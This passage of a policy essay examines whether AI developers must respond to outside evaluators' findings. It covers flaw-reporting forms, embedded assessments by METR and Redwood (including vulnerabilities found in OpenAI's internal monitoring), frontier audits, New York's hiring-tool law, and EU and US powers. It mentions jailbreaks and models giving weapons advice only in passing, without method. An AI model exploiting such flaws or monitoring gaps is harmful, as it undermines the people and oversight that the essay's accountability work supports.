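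The threat of publication also works differently for AI flaws. If Project Zero publishes the details of an unpatched software flaw, attackers can use them against the vendor's customers, who will ask why the vendor didn't fix it within 90 days. That risk puts as much pressure on the vendor as the embarrassment does. A tester who has found a way to get weapons advice from a model can't responsibly threaten to publish the exact prompts, because anyone might be a victim. A bias audit contains no such dangerous details, so publishing it mostly threatens the company's reputation. In both cases the company has less to fear from a publication deadline than a software vendor does, which is one reason a 90-day rule may not carry over directly to AI flaws.

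Inertia may also favor repair at a software company but release at an AI company. A software company with a patching team has a routine that ends in a repair, much like the city department that sends its letter every year. An AI company preparing a launch has a routine that ends in a release, with a date, a marketing plan and assigned staff, so the model comes out on schedule if nobody makes a decision about a new finding. A tester has a better chance of getting a response if the finding can enter the process as a failed check that someone must clear before the launch, because inaction then delays the release.

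## Attempts to require an answer to AI evaluation findings

Most outside evaluators have no power to delay a launch until someone clears their findings. The Belfer Center found no adequate public response to 86% of serious findings. It compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently.

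These are five separate powers, and a body can have one without the others. American examples, several of which Charnock and colleagues cite in their paper on embedded assessments, show the difference:

- **Access** lets an overseer see what the company sees. The nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a federal bank regulator stays permanently on site at banks with assets over $500 billion.
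- **Required response** entitles the overseer to an answer, even if the answer is no. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot order safety changes, but the transportation secretary must reply in writing to each recommendation it sends within 90 days.
- **Remedy** is the power to make a company fix or stop something. A slaughterhouse may not process animals for food unless a federal inspector is present.
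- **Verification** means checking that a fix works. The Food and Drug Administration often inspects a drug factory again before it closes a warning.
- **Follow-up** keeps a matter open until somebody settles it. The transportation board publishes the status of each recommendation, including those that the recipient has rejected.

### Flaw reports

Some findings get no answer because they never reach the right person. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a 2025 paper by 34 researchers including Longpre and Appel, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws. A report would identify the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates, and include tags that help the recipient set priorities. For a harmful answer, it should also give its frequency. For example, "The bank's chatbot gave away an address" might become "this version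 gave away an address in 14 of 200 attempts with these messages".

The group also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to every affected company, since similar models often share a flaw. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a working tool that does part of this job. The researchers first compared 12 existing reporting systems. One form had 7 fields and another had 53, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers also found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

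FLARE-AI's reporting form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Only six fields are compulsory. The software then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can send to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design.

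No recipient of a FLARE-AI report has to reply. FLARE-AI also keeps no central copy of the reports, so attackers can't use it to find unrepaired flaws, but nobody has a record of which flaws companies fixed. So far, Longpre and colleagues have mainly tested it in sessions where security researchers filed real flaws and pointed out confusing parts of the form. They leave its effect on how flaws are reported and handled to future research.

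The tool should make it harder for a company to claim that a report never arrived or lacked essential details. It will probably help less with reports of jailbreaks and other flaws that many vendors' policies exclude, because the vendor can still reject them as out of scope.

### Embedded assessments

An evaluator working inside a company can take a problem directly to the staff who can fix it. During METR's assessment at Anthropic in March 2026, the company fixed one serious fault less than 24 hours after METR identified it. But Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public report describes no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic refuses to act. The quick fix is evidence that Anthropic was willing to act on that fault, but it doesn't show what the company would have done about one that was more expensive to fix.

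The investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face had tighter limits. METR worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to Redwood's summary, OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 7 to 13 July. OpenAI first agreed to two days on site. After the investigators asked how it had put together the data and requested a fuller set of transcripts, it allowed more visits, for a total of six days.

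OpenAI could redact non-public information from any part of METR's report except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement makes it harder for a company to quietly delete a bad result, though readers still have to take METR's word for it. One online commenter on the report objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

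The investigation's effect is hard to isolate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI then tightened its monitoring, but it would almost certainly have done so anyway after an attack on another company. A later three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring was not a response to one incident. In it, one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's report, dated 22 October.

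Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators more access. Dario Amodei said Anthropic would give an outside team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact material that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access. A company could keep these commitments without fixing any problems the evaluators find.

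A company can also withdraw voluntary access. Amodei called Anthropic's commitment unilateral, and in February 2026 the company dropped an earlier unilateral promise about catastrophic risk. A contract could make withdrawal harder, but it could also contain an exit clause. Charnock and colleagues describe one that would let the developer block publication of the findings. The public would then learn only the purpose and dates of the work. If ten companies accepted assessments on those terms and the four with the worst results used the clause, readers would see six fairly good reports and might conclude that the industry was doing well.

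Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would make a senior employee accountable for its response and publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. Evaluators could take serious unresolved problems to the board and, as the practice matured, to a government body. These measures would come close to requiring developers to answer findings, though Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that escalation to government may be difficult to arrange while assessments remain voluntary.

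### Frontier AI audits

Auditors have the broader job of checking a company's claims and practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions.

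| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | Best current practice, recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess company-wide risks | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
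| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A company could still release a model after an AAL-2 audit established fairly reliably that a safeguard fails, because the assurance level doesn't determine what happens after a bad result. Brundage and colleagues rely on other people to apply pressure. For example, government buyers could require audits, and boards and some regulators would get the full report. Under the proposal, an audit's conclusions would also lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer held, so a company could not keep citing a good result after changing the model.

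According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. A company with vague commitments may easily pass such an audit.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is a test of a more modest duty, compulsory publication. It covers software that employers use to screen applicants for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for race and sex bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

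The main figure employers must publish under Local Law 144 is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool approves 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.40, has complied with the law and can keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, so a rejected applicant could cite the figure in court. Employers therefore have a reason to act on a bad result, but also to avoid publishing it.

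Few employers published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 of them, or 4.6%, and the required notices to applicants from 13. It is unclear how many of the others broke the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether their software is a covered tool, and some may not use any. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

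The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, makes the innocent explanation less convincing. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of their test calls did not reach the right department.

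Neither study measured whether employers changed or dropped a tool after a poor result. Together they are good evidence that a duty to publish achieves little when employers decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks. They are much weaker evidence of what publication would do if the city enforced the duty well.

### Legal powers over frontier models

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint experts to do so, and request access to the models, including their source code. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual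 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A published finding still doesn't oblige the Commission to use these powers. An official panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission then decides whether to investigate. An outside evaluator might therefore do better to write for that panel than for the developer. The Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, so a serious finding may require the developer to act even if the Commission does nothing. But under these powers, a developer must take a specific measure, such as withdrawing the model, only if the Commission demands it. Four months is too short to judge how readily the Commission will make such demands.

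Access for outside evaluators is less certain. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note in their earlier paper that the code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law does not require a developer to delay or change a model after a bad test result unless the developer's own framework requires it, and most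 frameworks leave a lot of room for judgement.

The US government relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily before release. Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order then asked companies to show powerful new models to the government before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

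A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework for testing AI models was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework sets out voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House had still not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders cannot tell what the government asks a company to do after a bad result. Voluntary arrangements can still affect deployment. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 after a White House request in June, but the government could make that request, or not make it, without explaining why.

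Two further proposals could create firmer duties. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who wanted something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that can fine American brokers and bar them from the business. An AI body would need similar penalties to make a developer act on a result it disliked. Fortune (2026) published an argument that the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would make independent verification a separate field and give insurers evidence for judging catastrophic risks.

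### The five powers compared

The table treats a power as present only if somebody other than the developer can insist on it.

| Arrangement | Access | Required response | Remedy | Verification | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | No | No | No | No | No |
| METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI | By agreement | None made public | No | By agreement | By agreement |
| Proposed frontier audits | Yes, once a company agrees | Not as a general duty | No | Yes, in later audits | Yes, through monitoring and repeat audits |
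| New York City | Limited, through the employer's auditor | Publication only | No | Weak | A new audit each year |
| California | Reports to the state | Not to outside findings | Only for breaking the law or a framework | Limited | Regular risk summaries |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, to its own requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US framework | Voluntary | Unknown | No power to block a launch | Unknown | Unknown |

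Companies and governments have made the most progress on giving evaluators access, while the Belfer Center's count suggests that the more obvious gap is in responding to findings. Access probably came first because companies give up less by granting it. A developer can admit evaluators, learn something useful from them and still make every decision itself. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how the promised access can produce useful results, but someone must also be responsible for responding to those results.

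A duty to respond is also the easiest requirement to add. A law could require a developer to reply within 60 days to any serious finding from a qualified evaluator, stating whether it accepts the result and what it will change, or why it will change nothing. The developer would still control the release. Outsiders could then distinguish a flaw that the developer fixed quietly from one that it disputed or ignored.

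Some companies would reply without addressing the findings, for example by stating that they take safety seriously. Requiring them to accept or reject each recommendation would make this harder.

### Cost, delay and capture

Embedded work takes up the time of a developer's engineers, lawyers and security staff. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to far outweigh this burden, partly because companies already have procedures for giving new employees equipment and access. Evaluators are more constrained, because few organisations can do this work and anyone who spends months inside one company is not testing other models. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so a shortage of skilled people may now limit METR, at least, more than a shortage of money.

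The objection about delay applies mainly to the power to order a remedy, such as holding back a model. Evaluators can examine versions of a model while training continues, and a company can answer a report without postponing anything. But holding back a model because of a mistaken finding could deprive users of a good product for weeks. This is a reason to require stronger evidence for ordering a company to hold back a model than for requiring it to reply.

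Capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee, is harder to prevent. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what becomes public. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that some evaluators also get money from developers whose models they help assess. Even honest evaluators who hope to be invited back may choose milder wording or leave out a criticism they are unsure of.

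Banking and auditing have partial remedies, including rules that make people wait before they join a company they have examined. Brundage and colleagues propose adding a body that audits the auditors and paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Rotating staff also helps, but new people need time to learn each company's systems, and the field has few replacements.

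*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies and that evaluators are not truly independent of them. A duty to respond would partly address the first criticism, because companies would have to justify leaving a flaw in place.

### Secrecy and immature tests

Some secrecy is necessary because a full report could reveal a company's defences to attackers or its training methods to competitors. Evaluators can address much of this problem by publishing a redacted version and giving the full one to the board or a regulator. Companies also worry that a court could force them to disclose a report. Charnock and colleagues note that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that expects the same may admit fewer evaluators or show them less, and if assessments remain voluntary,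 a careful company could face legal risks that a careless one avoids.

The government has good reason to keep test questions secret, since a developer could train a model on them, but secrecy about the rules is harder to defend. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the policy and obtained 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed very little. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes the complaint that the order sets no criteria for its "trusted partner" status, so nobody can properly assess who qualifies. The government could keep the test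 questions secret and still publish who decides, what a company must do after a bad result and how the company can appeal.

The science of AI evaluation may also not be ready for strict rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that no public or private institution has evaluated frontier models at scale. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports questions about the state of the science. These doubts are a further reason not to let a single test score decide a release.

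Immature tests are a much weaker reason to let companies stay silent. A developer that thinks a test was faulty can explain the fault in its reply, and the evaluator can correct the method and test again. New York's experience suggests a different worry, that a legislature will write a sensible duty without giving anyone the staff to enforce it.
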